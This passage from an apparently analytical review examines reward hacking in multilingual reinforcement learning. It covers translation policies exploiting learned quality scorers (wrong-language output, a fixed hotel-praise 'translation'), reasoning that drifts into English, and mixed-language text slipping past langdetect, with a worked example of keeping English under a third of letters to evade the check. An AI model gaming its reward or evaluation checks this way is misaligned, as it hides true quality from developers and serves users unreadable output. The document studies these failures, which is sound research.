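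Liu and colleagues do not break down the wrong-language outputs by language, but their figures suggest that the outputs were in English. If the policy always wrote in English, its output would be in the wrong language in 1,307 of the 1,414 directions, or 92.43%, which is exactly the reported figure. English is the correct target in the other 107 directions, 101 of them in the set that translates into English and 6 in the sets that translate out of the other test languages.

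Any other single test language would give the same percentage, but the xCOMET results fit English best. With the penalty for wrong-language output, the policy averaged 0.13 into the seven languages and 0.01 out of them. These averages make sense on a scale from 0 to 1. On xCOMET's usual scale from 0 to 100, they would be too low for a policy that still wrote 7.57% of its outputs in the right language, unless those outputs were almost worthless. If one of the seven languages scored about 0.9 and the rest scored zero, the average would be 0.13, and LLaMAX3 scored close to 0.9 only into English.

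This is an inference from a few numbers, and it doesn't fit well with the paper's description of the policy as repeating its source sentences. A policy that only copied would never write in the target language, so its rate would be 100%. A policy that translated everything into English and paraphrased English sources would be consistent with both the rate and the printed examples of untranslated English.

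If the policy drifted into English, the fall in length to 40 tokens would be weak evidence that it left things out. English takes fewer tokens than most languages to express the same content, so even complete English translations would be shorter on average than references in a hundred languages.

### The repaired reward

Liu and colleagues repaired the reward by adding a language check and a measure of word coverage. For a source $x$ and an output $y$, the new reward is

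$$r(x,y) = \begin{cases} -25 & \text{if } y \text{ is in the wrong language} \\ r_{\mathrm{qe}}(x,y) + \alpha\, r_{\mathrm{wa}}(x,y') & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $r_{\mathrm{qe}}$ is the MetricX score, $r_{\mathrm{wa}}$ is the word-alignment score, $\alpha$ is its weight (20 in the final version), and $y'$ is the output with any detected foreign-language segments masked. Masking keeps copied source words from earning credit.

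The penalty of −25 is the lowest score MetricX can give, so an output in the wrong language can never score higher than one in the right language. If all eight outputs in a GRPO group are in the wrong language, the penalty cancels out, as would any fault the whole group shares. If only one is in the right language and it scores above −25, its advantage is about 2.65 and each of the others gets about −0.38. LLaMAX3 started with 92% of its outputs in the right language overall, so most groups probably contained some to reinforce. The penalty would help much less with a policy that could hardly write the target language.

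To calculate the word-alignment score, a multilingual model represents each word as a vector and looks for pairs of words in the source and the output that match closely in both directions. Precision $P$ is the number of pairs divided by the number of words in the output, and recall $R$ is the number of pairs divided by the number of words in the source. The score combines them:

$$r_{\mathrm{wa}} = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

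Suppose the source has ten words and nine of them have a match. For an output of ten words, precision and recall are both 0.9, so the score is 0.9. If the output has ten more words without a match, precision falls to 0.45 and the score to 0.6. With $\alpha = 20$, the padding lowers the reward by 6 points, which is more than the gap between any two of the MetricX scores quoted above. Omitted content lowers recall in the same way.

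The language check alone nearly eliminated wrong-language output and raised average xCOMET from 65.0 before training to 71.9, but spBLEU fell from 17.3 to 13.0. Liu and colleagues attribute the fall to over-translation. However, the outputs were slightly shorter on average than before training (79 tokens instead of 83), so length alone cannot explain the fall, and the wording must have changed in other ways.

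*Translation with Thought* (2026) describes a similar split between metrics. When its researchers rewarded a policy only for a score from the COMET family, that score stayed high while BLEU, the older measure on which spBLEU is based, fell rapidly. They blame vague paraphrases and words copied from the source.

Adding word alignment raised spBLEU to 19.5 and left xCOMET almost unchanged at 71.3. Liu and colleagues chose the weight $\alpha$ by training LLaMAX3 with six values and comparing the results on a separate set of sentences. Outputs in the wrong language again received the minimum neural score.

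| Weight $\alpha$ | spBLEU | MetricX | xCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 12.88 | −4.38 | 73.58 |
| **5** | 18.32 | −4.82 | 73.99 |
| **10** | 19.21 | −5.17 | 73.44 |
| **15** | 19.55 | −5.15 | 72.85 |
| **20** | 19.71 | −5.27 | 72.53 |
| **25** | 16.66 | −5.35 | 71.09 |

Between 0 and 20, spBLEU rises, mostly in the first step, while MetricX mostly gets worse and xCOMET declines after a small gain at 5. Liu and colleagues chose 20 because they trusted spBLEU more, reasoning that training had optimized a neural metric and could have inflated the neural scores. That is reasonable, but spBLEU rewards the exact wording of the reference, and the word-alignment score rewards a close match between individual words, so both may favour literal translations over equally good free ones.

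The human evaluation compared only the untrained policy with the fully repaired version. For translation from Azerbaijani into Portuguese, native speakers preferred the repaired version's output in 42% of cases and called the two equal in 34%. For English into Kannada, the figures were 51% and 39%. These results are good evidence that the repaired reward improved translation in those two directions. They do not show whether people would prefer a weight of 20 to a weight of 5, or how much harm the quality score did once the language check was in place.

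The repaired reward helped most where LLaMAX3 had been weak. The model's spBLEU rose from 12.2 to 18.0 for translation into Turkish and from 13.2 to 17.2 into Swahili, but only from 32.2 to 32.6 into English. The share of Swahili translations in the right language rose from 83% to nearly 100%. The appendices list the same starting figure, 83.29%, for Arabic and Swahili, so one of the two may be a copying error.

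### Large languages fail too

The experiment shows reward hacking in a policy that covers many low-resource languages, but it does not show that scarce data caused it. The printed examples of bad outputs with good scores all have large target languages (Chinese, Spanish, Polish and German). The collapse also affected large languages. Half of the 1,414 translation directions are into the seven test languages, of which only Swahili is clearly low-resource for most models. Even if every output in the correct language had come from this half, about 85% of the outputs there would still have been in the wrong language.

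It is also unknown whether a policy trained on the quality score alone would collapse in directions it already translates well, because nobody tested this. Liu and colleagues kept only directions in which the policy's spBLEU was between 1 and 20 before training, which excluded the directions it handled well and those it could barely translate. They also trained without this filter, but only with the repaired reward.

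He et al. (2024) came nearer to such a comparison. For each source sentence, they sampled eight translations from the policy, then trained it on the one that a quality estimation model scored highest. They trained two policies, NLLB and Llama 2, in a setting with more data (English with German and Chinese) and one with less (Ukrainian with English and Czech). Their main test was BLEURT, a neural metric that compares a translation with a reference. The table shows the average BLEURT score before and after training with the same quality estimation model.

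| | More data | Less data |
|---|---|---|
| **NLLB 1.3B** | 61.2 → 61.7 | 59.4 → 41.4 |
| **Llama 2 7B** | 67.6 → 69.7 | 58.6 → 69.6 |

NLLB collapsed only in the setting with less data, where many of its translations were in the wrong language. COMET rose by 2.4 points in the same run, even though it uses reference translations. Llama 2 used the same scorer but improved more in the setting with less data, so data scarcity alone does not predict the collapse.

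NLLB's scores in individual directions do not track how much data the target language has either. Its score from Ukrainian into English fell from 62.7 to 33.2, while its score from English into Ukrainian rose from 70.2 to 72.5. Ukrainian and Czech also have far more data than languages such as Bodo. The setting with less data used a tenth as many translated sentence pairs in the policy's initial training, so the contrast between the settings may have more to do with how well that training prepared NLLB than with the languages.

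NLLB lost 18 points without filtering but gained 6.6 when candidates in the wrong language or with an implausible length were rejected. He et al. warn that this fix depends on language detectors, which are unreliable for languages with very little data.

*BLEURT Has Universal Translations* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2023) trained translation models to maximize various metrics. When the target was BLEURT, scores on other metrics stayed fairly stable for translation into English but fell sharply for translation from English into German and Chinese. The English-to-German model learned to output praise for a hotel's location and helpful staff, regardless of the source text. Two nearly identical versions of this praise made up more than a third of its output on 3,003 test sentences. BLEURT gave one of them a score of 0.87 when the reference translation was "123".

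Yan and colleagues trace the text to hotel reviews that were common in the translation data, and suspect that BLEURT's own training data contributed. Translation into English could also fail, as when optimizing BARTScore produced output that repeated the word "Mallorca". German and Chinese both have plenty of data, so none of these failures required a low-resource language.

Low-resource languages may still be more exposed to this problem. The worse a policy translates into the requested language, the more reward it can gain by switching to one it writes well. Testing this would require training separate policies from the same model, with the same scorer, on translation directions that differ mainly in how much data the target language has.

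### Mixed text in a Tibetan study

In *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3 4B on Tibetan, which is low-resource by any standard. They first trained the model on 5,000 examples so that it could produce usable output, then used GRPO to train it on Tibetan–Chinese translation and Tibetan headline writing. The main reward was the similarity in meaning between the output and a reference.

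To keep mixed-language text from exploiting this reward, Zhang and colleagues added a check for mixed scripts, which is easy for Tibetan and Chinese because their characters do not overlap. The total reward was

$$R = 1.5\,R_{\mathrm{sim}} + R_{\mathrm{lang}}$$

where $R_{\mathrm{sim}}$ is the rescaled similarity, from 0 to 1, and $R_{\mathrm{lang}}$ is 1 for consistent output and 0 for mixed output. Zhang and colleagues call the check a hard constraint, but the formula allows a mixed output to win. A mixed output with a similarity of 0.9 earns 1.35, whereas a consistent one with a similarity of 0.2 earns 1.3. The −25 penalty in *Mending the Holes* does not allow such a trade.

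With the check, average similarity in translation rose from 0.559 after the initial training to 0.716. Zhang and colleagues report that without it the policy often mixed Tibetan and Chinese, but they do not say how often. They also do not report a run that rewarded similarity alone. Their only run without the check also rewarded BLEU, and its average similarity was 0.231, far below where the policy had started. If the policy had been exploiting the similarity score by mixing languages, that score should have risen. The fall looks more like failed training than reward hacking, unless the BLEU part of the reward rose enough to offset it.

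## Reasoning that switches to English when only the answer is scored

A translation policy that switches languages exploits a flaw in a learned scorer. Policies trained on mathematics problems can also end up writing in the wrong language, even when a program scores them by comparing the final number with the known answer. A model that starts training by working through Ukrainian problems in Ukrainian may finish by doing so in English, with more accurate answers than before. *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025) uses the term "cross-lingual collapse" for this drift of a model's written reasoning into its dominant training language during reinforcement learning.

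### How correct answers reinforce English

The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, whatever language the reasoning is in. Because sampling is random, a few attempts at a Ukrainian problem may come out in English. If the policy reasons better in English, those attempts are right more often and tend to get positive advantages. The update then makes their text more probable, including the choice of English, so the next round contains more English attempts.

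Suppose the policy attempts a Ukrainian problem eight times, six times in Ukrainian and twice in English. Two of the Ukrainian attempts and both English attempts are right, so the mean reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is also 0.5. GRPO gives each right attempt an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. The English attempts average +1, and the Ukrainian attempts average (2 − 4)/6, or about −0.33. GRPO reinforces the two correct Ukrainian attempts as strongly as the English ones, but the four wrong Ukrainian attempts outweigh them, so on balance the policy moves towards English.

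The same calculation works for other numbers. Let $p$ be the share of attempts in English, $a_{\mathrm{en}}$ and $a_{\mathrm{uk}}$ the accuracy in each language, and $s$ the standard deviation of the rewards. In a simple model where the policy picks one language at the start of each attempt, the push towards English is proportional to

$$p\,(1-p)\,\frac{a_{\mathrm{en}} - a_{\mathrm{uk}}}{s}$$

Training does not push the policy toward English if the policy never tries English or is equally accurate in both languages. The push is weak while English is rare and gets stronger as English becomes more common, so a long stable period could end in a sudden switch. A pilot run in *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* fits this pattern, as the share of Ukrainian words fell sharply between about steps 100 and 250 while accuracy jumped.

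### Three small models in five languages

For the main experiment, the researchers used GPT-4o to translate GSM8K, a set of school word problems in English, into Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Thai and Ukrainian. They trained Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen2.5 1.5B and OLMo 2 1B separately on each language with GRPO. To measure the language of the reasoning, they removed formulas and counted the remaining words by script. Words in Latin letters counted as English, including labels such as "Step 1".

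Llama's accuracy on Ukrainian problems rose by 17.1 points to 70.9%, while the share of Ukrainian words fell to 0.3%. The table shows the percentage of words in the target language before and after training, with the gain in accuracy in brackets.

| | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | OLMo 2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chinese** | 95.5 → 94.1 (+7.4) | 92.3 → 92.9 (+1.3) | 75.8 → 0.3 (+34.3) |
| **Japanese** | 97.0 → 96.4 (+6.6) | 96.5 → 95.8 (+7.5) | 86.2 → 2.3 (+45.4) |
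| **Korean** | 90.5 → 82.4 (+14.5) | 96.7 → 94.3 (+3.5) | 93.7 → 14.3 (+39.9) |
| **Thai** | 94.2 → 84.1 (+16.3) | 87.2 → 8.3 (+31.7) | 81.7 → 1.4 (+27.2) |
| **Ukrainian** | 82.9 → 0.3 (+17.1) | 98.8 → 99.3 (+4.9) | 75.8 → 0.3 (+37.8) |

The researchers conclude that drift depends on a language's resources, and describe it as minimal in Chinese and Japanese, moderate in Korean and catastrophic in Thai and Ukrainian. Their results only partly support this. Llama and Qwen did keep Chinese and Japanese, but each collapsed in only one of the two lowest-resource languages. Qwen lost Thai and kept Ukrainian, while Llama lost Ukrainian and kept most of its Thai. OLMo 2 lost all five languages, and its Chinese collapsed as completely as its Ukrainian.

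OLMo 2 learned mostly from English text, so all five languages are scarce in its training data. Its results fit a gradient based on each model's own training data better than one based on the language alone. It is unclear whether this also explains the difference between Llama and Qwen, because the resource levels come from a study of web text rather than from the models' training data.

The amount of English in a model's output before training is a better guide to which language Llama and Qwen stopped reasoning in. Before training, 9.4% of Qwen's words on Thai problems were English, compared with 0.7% on Ukrainian problems. For Llama, the figures were 6.1% in Thai and 16.0% in Ukrainian. Each model switched to English in the language where it had used the most English before training, which was Thai for Qwen and Ukrainian for Llama.

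Accuracy before training is less informative. Qwen started with almost the same accuracy in Thai (36.6%) and Ukrainian (34.8%), and Llama kept reasoning in Korean, its weakest language. This fits the formula above, in which the policy must already produce some English reasoning before the reward can favour it. However, the pattern comes from only ten runs, and nobody predicted it.

Much of the improvement in accuracy seems to come from the switch itself. The seven runs that collapsed gained at least 17.1 points each, and the other eight gained at most 16.3. The researchers also tested a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 on the same problems in English and Chinese. After training on Chinese, the share of problems it solved only in English fell from 35.8% to 9.9%, and the share it solved in both languages rose from 46.4% to 79.7%. It had apparently learned to apply its English reasoning to Chinese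 questions. Llama's Thai run is a partial exception, since it gained almost as much as the Ukrainian run while 84% of its words stayed Thai.

Larger models also differed from one another. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 switched to English when trained on either Chinese or Korean, whereas Llama 3.1 8B kept more than 90% of its words in the target language in both cases. The researchers did not train these larger models on Thai or Ukrainian.

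### Harder problems in Korean

A policy that reasons in the prompt's language on easy problems can switch to another language on harder ones. After 2,000 steps on Korean GSM8K, 94.0% of Qwen's words on the GSM8K test were still Korean. When the researchers added about 7,000 harder problems, also in Korean, the share fell to 14.5%.

Accuracy rose only from 43.1% to 47.5% on GSM8K, but from 27.1% to 46.7% on MATH500, which has harder problems. The researchers attribute the difference to a wider gap between the model's abilities in English and Korean on harder problems. The harder set also added more varied training data, which may account for some of the gain.

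The Korean problems alone did not cause the switch. When the researchers trained Qwen to imitate Korean solutions to the same two sets of problems, 96.8% of its words on GSM8K remained Korean, but its accuracy on MATH500 was only 30.9%, far below the result of reinforcement learning.

The switch to English helped in mathematics, but it also spread to general-knowledge questions, where it brought little benefit. On multiple-choice questions in Korean, the policy trained on the harder problems wrote 23.4% of its words in Korean and answered 33.4% of the questions correctly. The policy trained on GSM8K alone wrote 71.6% of its words in Korean and answered 31.5% correctly.

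### The cost of keeping the language

The researchers tried several ways to prevent the collapse of Llama's Ukrainian. Two of them added a language-consistency reward, which was either proportional to the share of Ukrainian words or a fixed bonus if at least half of the words were Ukrainian. A third method discarded mostly English outputs and sampled new ones.

They also made sampling less random, either by lowering the temperature, which favours probable tokens more strongly, or by drawing only from the most probable tokens (top-p). Finally, they mixed Korean, Chinese and English problems into the training data.

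| | Accuracy on Ukrainian GSM8K | Ukrainian words |
|---|---|---|
| **Before training** | 53.8% | 82.9% |
| **Correctness reward only** | 70.9% | 0.3% |
| **Reward for share of Ukrainian** | 62.5% | 81.6% |
| **Bonus for mostly Ukrainian output** | 62.1% | 85.0% |
| **English outputs discarded** | 63.8% | 88.0% |
| **Temperature lowered to 0.8** | 65.6% | 81.2% |
| **Top-p lowered to 0.8** | 64.2% | 81.9% |
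| **Training in four languages** | 63.5% | 79.6% |

With each remedy in the table, the policy was 5 to 9 points less accurate than the collapsed policy but 8 to 12 points more accurate than before training, and it used about as much Ukrainian as it had at the start. Training could therefore achieve roughly half to two thirds of the original gain without the switch to English. Adding only Korean problems did not help, as the policy still wrote almost entirely in English.

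The sampling results are good evidence for the mechanism. Both changes to sampling make improbable text rarer without rewarding Ukrainian or altering the correctness reward. If English attempts seldom appear, the reward has little English to reinforce.

A language-consistency reward works by making up for lower accuracy in the target language. The first version in the table was

$$r(y) = r_{\mathrm{corr}}(y) + 0.5\,w(y)$$

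where $r_{\mathrm{corr}}$ is 1 for a correct answer and $w$ is the share of words in the target language. A correct answer with purely English reasoning earns 1, and one with purely Ukrainian reasoning earns 1.5. A wrong answer in Ukrainian still earns 0.5.

This bonus can offset an accuracy gap of up to 50 points. In the example with eight attempts, the gap is 67 points, so the English attempts would still earn more on average (1.0 against 0.83). A bonus that is large enough for Ukrainian may therefore be too small for a language in which the policy rarely answers correctly. Raising the bonus is risky too, because a policy can collect a language reward without reasoning properly in the language, as *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* reports.

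DeepSeek and the French company Mistral used such rewards to train their reasoning models. The first version of *DeepSeek-R1* sometimes mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, so the developers added the reward for the final version. When they trained a 7-billion-parameter model with and without the reward, the version with it did about as well in mathematics and slightly worse in coding. They accepted this drop because people prefer readable reasoning.

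*Magistral* (2025) reports that early versions of Mistral's model mixed English, Chinese and Russian words. The developers translated 10% of their English problems into six other languages and added a reward bonus of 0.1 when a classifier found that the problem, the reasoning and the answer were all in the same language. They report that this nearly eliminated language mixing and maintained performance.

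A correct answer earned 0.9, so the bonus could offset an accuracy gap of only about 11 points. That may have been enough, because the gaps were small. On AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, the model scored 73.6% in English and between 63.7% (Chinese) and 69.3% (Spanish) in the other languages. The developers suggest that constraining the language may have caused this drop, but they say the drop was roughly the same in the model they started from. They did not report a run without the bonus, so the bonus's effect on accuracy is unknown.

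Both projects studied large languages, and the loss of accuracy can be much greater in others. *Show Your Work in Swahili* (Lundin, Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which Hwang and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 with a reward for staying in the language of the question. The model's output stayed in Swahili, but its accuracy on Swahili problems fell from 14.0% to between 2.1% and 3.7%. The reward may not explain the whole drop, because Hwang and colleagues combined it with training on machine-translated questions.

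According to *LANG* (2026), prompting Qwen2.5 3B to reason in the language of the question raised consistency from 23.3% to 85.1% on one benchmark but reduced accuracy by 11.3%.

### Nine models and a smaller gap

The drawback was less severe in a much larger set of experiments. *GRPO Beyond English* (Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues, 2026) trained nine Qwen3, Gemma 3 and SmolLM3 models, with up to 8 billion parameters, in 11 languages. The training problems were automatically generated puzzles in areas such as arithmetic, logic and geometry, and they became harder as the model improved.

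A correct answer earned 1 point, plus half a point for the right format and half a point for reasoning in the chosen language. The chosen language was English in one set of runs and the language of the prompt in the other. A wrong answer earned nothing, even if the reasoning was in the chosen language.

On languages seen in training, policies rewarded for using English did so in 90.7% of outputs, and those rewarded for using the prompt's language did so in 94.9%. Reasoning in English was more accurate, but by an average of only 1.3 to 4.1 points, depending on the model. The advantage was considerably larger for prompts in Bengali, Telugu and Swahili than for those in French, Chinese, Japanese or German.

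These averages leave out some of the hardest cases. Dobler and colleagues rewarded reasoning in the prompt's language only if the model already used that language in at least 2.5% of its reasoning before this training, because a reward cannot reinforce something that never appears. For SmolLM3 and most of the post-trained Qwen3 models, Chinese was the only language other than English to qualify. A developer who wanted one of these models to reason in Telugu would first have to teach it to do so.

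When Dobler and colleagues rewarded Gemma 3 1B for reasoning in Swahili, it became much worse at easy mathematics than before training. The same thing happened to Gemma 3 4B in Bengali. Both models improved when rewarded for reasoning in English instead. The 1B model did not have this problem in Bengali, nor did the 4B model in Swahili.

Rewarding English reasoning did not prevent every regression. After training on Swahili or Telugu prompts, three post-trained Qwen3 models became far worse at unfamiliar tasks containing English text. They kept their performance in the training language. On hard mathematics, Qwen3 4B lost an average of 15.7 points in the language of its training prompts and 20.7 points in other languages. Training on English prompts mostly avoided these losses. Each run used a single random seed, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

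As in *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language*, English reasoning tends to produce more correct answers, especially in languages with less data, and the outcome depends on the model as well as the language. Gemma's opposite results in Swahili and Bengali resemble those of Llama and Qwen in Thai and Ukrainian.

The studies differ on how much scores drop when a model keeps reasoning in the user's language. In the smaller study, Llama lost 5 to 9 points in Ukrainian, more than the average loss for any model in the larger study by Dobler and colleagues. The larger study used newer models, adjusted the difficulty of the problems, and averaged results over several languages with plenty of data. It also compared two language rewards with each other, while the smaller study compared remedies with a policy that could use any language.

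The smaller study also concludes that GRPO pushes all models towards their dominant language. Dobler and colleagues cannot test this directly, because every run rewarded a particular reasoning language. But they found that Qwen3 4B Base and Gemma 3 1B kept reasoning in the prompt's language in a few training languages, even though the reward favoured English. A preference for English is evidently not strong enough to take over in every model.

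### Equal accuracy with and without English

Li, Li and colleagues (2026) came closer to a direct test in *What Does Post-Training Change in Multilingual Reasoning?* They first taught Qwen3 4B to reason in six languages by having it imitate translated solutions. They then trained two policies from this model, one rewarded for correctness alone and the other with an added reward for the target language. They used PPO, which is older than GRPO and estimates the expected reward with a separate model instead of averaging over a group.

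| | After imitation | Correctness only | Correctness and language |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct answers** | 61.4% | 60.5% | 60.1% |
| **Reasoning in the requested language** | 99.4% | 8.7% | 99.8% |
| **Outputs that failed to finish** | 21.1% | 0.3% | 0.5% |

The figures are averages over Chinese, Spanish, French, Arabic and Russian, none of which is usually considered a low-resource language. Because the average is 8.7%, no single language can have stayed above 44%, so even Chinese mostly disappeared from the reasoning.

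The return to English brought no lasting advantage in accuracy. The model may have switched because its English outputs were more likely to finish. After the imitation stage, 3.2% of English outputs did not finish, compared with 21.1% in the other languages, where the model often got stuck in loops. An output without an answer gets no reward, so English would have had a clear advantage early in training. The policy with the language reward learned to finish in all five languages, which suggests that the switch to English was a shortcut around a problem that training could have fixed.

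The comparison is not perfectly fair, because the policy with the language reward trained for longer, in two phases with different settings. Each policy also had only one run, and the test had 70 problems. These limitations could hide a modest loss of accuracy, but they are unlikely to explain the 91-point gap in the language of the reasoning.

Models first trained by imitation don't always switch to English when only the answer is scored. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) found that Greek reasoning persisted through training on accuracy alone.

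### Whether the switch is reward hacking

Cross-lingual collapse meets two of the conditions for reward hacking. English reasoning becomes more common under optimization, and it does so because it earns more reward. It is debatable whether it also fails the intended goal, because answers improved in most of these experiments.

If the goal is a correct answer, switching to English is a good method. Llama solved more of the Ukrainian problems after the switch. The improvement appeared on test problems it had not trained on, so it did not come from an error in the checker. *Beyond English-Centric Training* (2025) considers whether inconsistent language during reasoning might explain why reinforcement learning transfers so well between languages. On this view, a language-consistency reward makes the model less accurate for the sake of appearance.

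The instructions in these experiments don't always rule out English either. The Korean prompt in *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* calls for a step-by-step solution and a boxed final answer, but doesn't require the solution to be in Korean. Mistral's prompt explicitly requires the model to write its reasoning and summary in the user's language.

The argument for calling the switch a hack is that people who need to follow the reasoning may not read English. Lundin and colleagues, who have Swahili-speaking pupils in mind, count a correct answer with English reasoning as a failure. They trained their own model on both its answer and the similarity of its reasoning to a Swahili solution. A teacher or auditor who doesn't read English would have the same trouble following English reasoning as the pupil.

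A collapsed model may use English in its final response as well as in its hidden notes. *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* describes outputs in which both the reasoning and the final response were in English. In one example, the model is given a Japanese question about the total number of roses and dahlias in a vase. It replies entirely in English and changes the dahlias to daisies, but its total of 15 is correct, so it would still receive the full correctness reward.

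The dispute is therefore mostly about the purpose of the training. If only the answer matters, Llama's switch from Ukrainian to English is not reward hacking, because true quality rose along with the reward. If the user also needs to follow the reasoning, the switch is reward hacking, and the rise in accuracy hides the failure. The researchers who trained Llama explicitly wanted it to reason in Ukrainian, so the switch counts as a hack by their own goal.

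The policy that Li and colleagues trained on correctness alone is harder to defend, because its accuracy did not improve. The share of correct answers barely changed during training, while their success rate, which counted only outputs that were correct, complete and in the requested language, fell from 60.2% to 5.0%.

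## Mixed-language text that passes a language check

Developers usually counter a drift into English by rewarding output in the user's language, as DeepSeek and Mistral did. Software has to decide which outputs qualify, because nobody can read millions of them during training. A policy can then earn the reward with any text the software accepts, even if a Thai reader could not follow it.

### How detectors reach a verdict

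Most language detectors are small classifiers that look at short strings of letters. Many of them use fastText, an open-source toolkit that turns each word into a vector based on the letter sequences in it and then averages the vectors over the whole text. Radoła, Crego and Yvon (2026), in *Improving Language Identification for Code-Switched Utterances with Integer Linear Programming*, give the probability of language $l$ for a text $w$ as

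$$P(l \mid w) = \frac{\exp(b_l \cdot e(w))}{\sum_{l'} \exp(b_{l'} \cdot e(w))}$$

where $e(w)$ is the average vector and $b_l$ is a vector for the language. The probabilities add up to 1 over all languages. They measure how sure the classifier is of a single answer, which is different from the share of the text in each language. For a sentence in two languages, such a classifier often returns only the dominant one, as Kargaran, Yvon and Schütze (2024), in *MaskLID*, point out.

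The langdetect library identifies languages by sampling the text. According to the source code distributed by Debian, each round starts with all languages equally likely. The library then draws random sequences of one to three letters from the text and updates the probabilities after each draw. A round normally ends when one language's probability passes 0.99999. The library averages the results of seven rounds and reports only languages with an average probability above 0.1.

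Before sampling a text, langdetect deletes all Latin letters if non-Latin characters outnumber them by more than two to one. This removes stray English from a page in another script, but it also lets English make up almost a third of the letters in a Thai text without affecting the result. By default, the library ignores everything after the first 10,000 characters.

A simpler check counts characters by script. It separates Thai or Tibetan from English well, but it cannot separate Swahili or German from English because all three use the Latin alphabet.

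### Error rates on mixed text and rare languages

*GlotLID* (Kargaran, Imani and colleagues, 2023) presents a detector for 1,665 languages, built with fastText. MaskLID finds a second language in a sentence by running a detector such as GlotLID, removing the words that fit the main language, and running the detector again on the rest. Radoła and colleagues tested GlotLID and MaskLID on 500 mixed sentences, such as Turkish with English or Basque with Spanish, and 500 single-language sentences. The table shows how often each method returned exactly the right set of languages.

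| | Mixed sentences | Single-language sentences |
|---|---|---|
| **GlotLID, most probable language** | 0% | 98% |
| **GlotLID, two most probable languages** | 22% | 0% |
| **GlotLID, all languages above 0.1** | 9% | 94% |
| **GlotLID with MaskLID** | 31% | 69% |
| **Retrained detector with MaskLID** | 39% | 96% |

The zeros are inevitable, since a tool that gives one label can't be fully right about text in two languages, and a tool that gives two can't be fully right about text in one. The other results show that mixed text is hard even for a tool designed for it. MaskLID depends on predictions for single words, and GlotLID gave the correct language an average probability of 0.98 for whole sentences but only 0.31 for single words. It labelled "i the same lady how u doing" as Norwegian. Radoła and colleagues retrained a detector on isolated words as well as sentences, which raised the average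 for single words to 0.50.

Detectors also make more errors in rare languages. GlotLID's average F1, which reflects both missed and false detections and is 1 for a perfect detector, was 0.96 on a benchmark of 177 mostly larger languages and 0.78 on another with 342. Both averages exclude languages on which GlotLID had done worst in earlier tests. Many of the errors were confusions of closely related languages, such as Bosnian and Croatian, or Dyula and Bambara. *OpenLID-v3* (2026) recommends separate benchmarks for such groups, because a high overall score can hide these errors.

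A language detector's labels are less reliable for languages that are rare in its input. In one GlotLID test, 91% of the sentences labelled as Dzongkha, the national language of Bhutan, were Dzongkha. When the researchers made Tibetan a hundred times more common, the figure fell to 9%.

Reinforcement learning could run into the same problem, because the policy's outputs determine the mix of languages being checked. Suppose a policy should write in a rare language but does so in only 10 of 1,000 outputs and uses a related language in the other 990. If the detector wrongly accepts 1% of those 990, about half of the language rewards go to outputs in the wrong language.

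In *CommonLID*, Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues (2026) compared eight language detectors on several benchmarks, including a new one of web text labelled by speakers of 109 languages. They conclude that earlier benchmarks overestimate accuracy on web text for many languages. For languages with little data, detectors have often learned mainly from religious texts, which are very different from a solution to an algebra problem. While cleaning their data, Ortiz Suarez and colleagues used another detector to remove English lines, but they exempted Shona, Southern Sotho, Irish and two other languages because the detector mistook too many lines in those languages for English. A reward that included such a filter would penalize good Shona text.

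Detection can be more accurate than this in smaller languages. *AdaMame* (Ki, Duh and Carpuat, 2026) tested the Lingua detector on 200 mathematical solutions per language, and it was right at least 98% of the time in all 11 languages, including Swahili and Telugu. However, the test measured only whether Lingua named the expected language, not whether it noticed a second one.

### A Thai solution with four English lines

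Checking a whole response can miss English that checking each line would catch. Suppose a solution to a Thai problem has six lines in Thai with 60 characters each and four in English with 40 letters each. It contains 360 Thai characters and 160 Latin letters. Since 360 is more than twice 160, langdetect deletes the English and classifies the whole solution as Thai, so it passes the check.

A line-level check runs the detector on each line separately. The English lines contain no Thai characters, so langdetect keeps their letters and can recognize them as English. The solution then scores 0.6 and fails any check that requires, say, 90% of the lines to be in Thai.

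The result of the whole-response check depends on line length. If all ten lines had 50 characters each, there would be 300 Thai characters and 200 Latin letters, and langdetect would keep the English. Thai might still be the most probable language, but some of the seven rounds could identify the text as English, and a check that allows only one detected language would reject the solution. Such a check can therefore favour a policy that keeps its English just below a third of the letters.

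### M-Thinker's two rewards

A policy gains more by exploiting this gap if another part of the reward favours English reasoning. In *Think Natively*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2025) combined a language check with such a reward in M-Thinker, a model meant to reason in the user's language without the usual loss of accuracy. They trained it on mathematics in French, Portuguese, Japanese, Korean and Thai.

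For each problem, they took a correct English solution that the model itself had written. An LLM judge, DeepSeek-V3, listed the key intermediate results in this solution and calculated what share of them also appeared in the new solution. This share, $R_{\mathrm{cta}}$, runs from 0 to 1. The total reward was

$$R = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the format or language check fails} \\ R_{\mathrm{acc}}\,(1 + R_{\mathrm{cta}}) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

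where $R_{\mathrm{acc}}$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A correct answer that passes both checks earns between 1 and 2, so failing the language check costs more than getting the answer wrong.

The penalty is severe, but the language check is coarse. The reasoning and the answer each pass if langdetect reports only the correct language. The judge is told to check only whether the mathematical results match, so an English phrase in the middle of a Thai sentence does not affect its verdict. Zhang and colleagues also trained without a KL penalty.

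The table shows their results for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, averaged over the five training languages on a benchmark of competition mathematics.

| | Correct answers | Consistent language (langdetect) |
|---|---|---|
| **Before training** | 34.8% | 6.0% |
| **Correctness reward only** | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| **Language check, no judge** | 31.7% | 99.2% |
| **Language check and judge, first round** | 35.6% | 99.2% |
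| **Language check and judge, second round** | 42.7% | 99.5% |

By this account, the judge made the model more accurate without making it less consistent. But the same detector supplied the reward and measured consistency, so a score close to 100% would not show whether the policy had learned to write Thai or only to pass langdetect. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not try other detectors and say they will look for a more accurate one.

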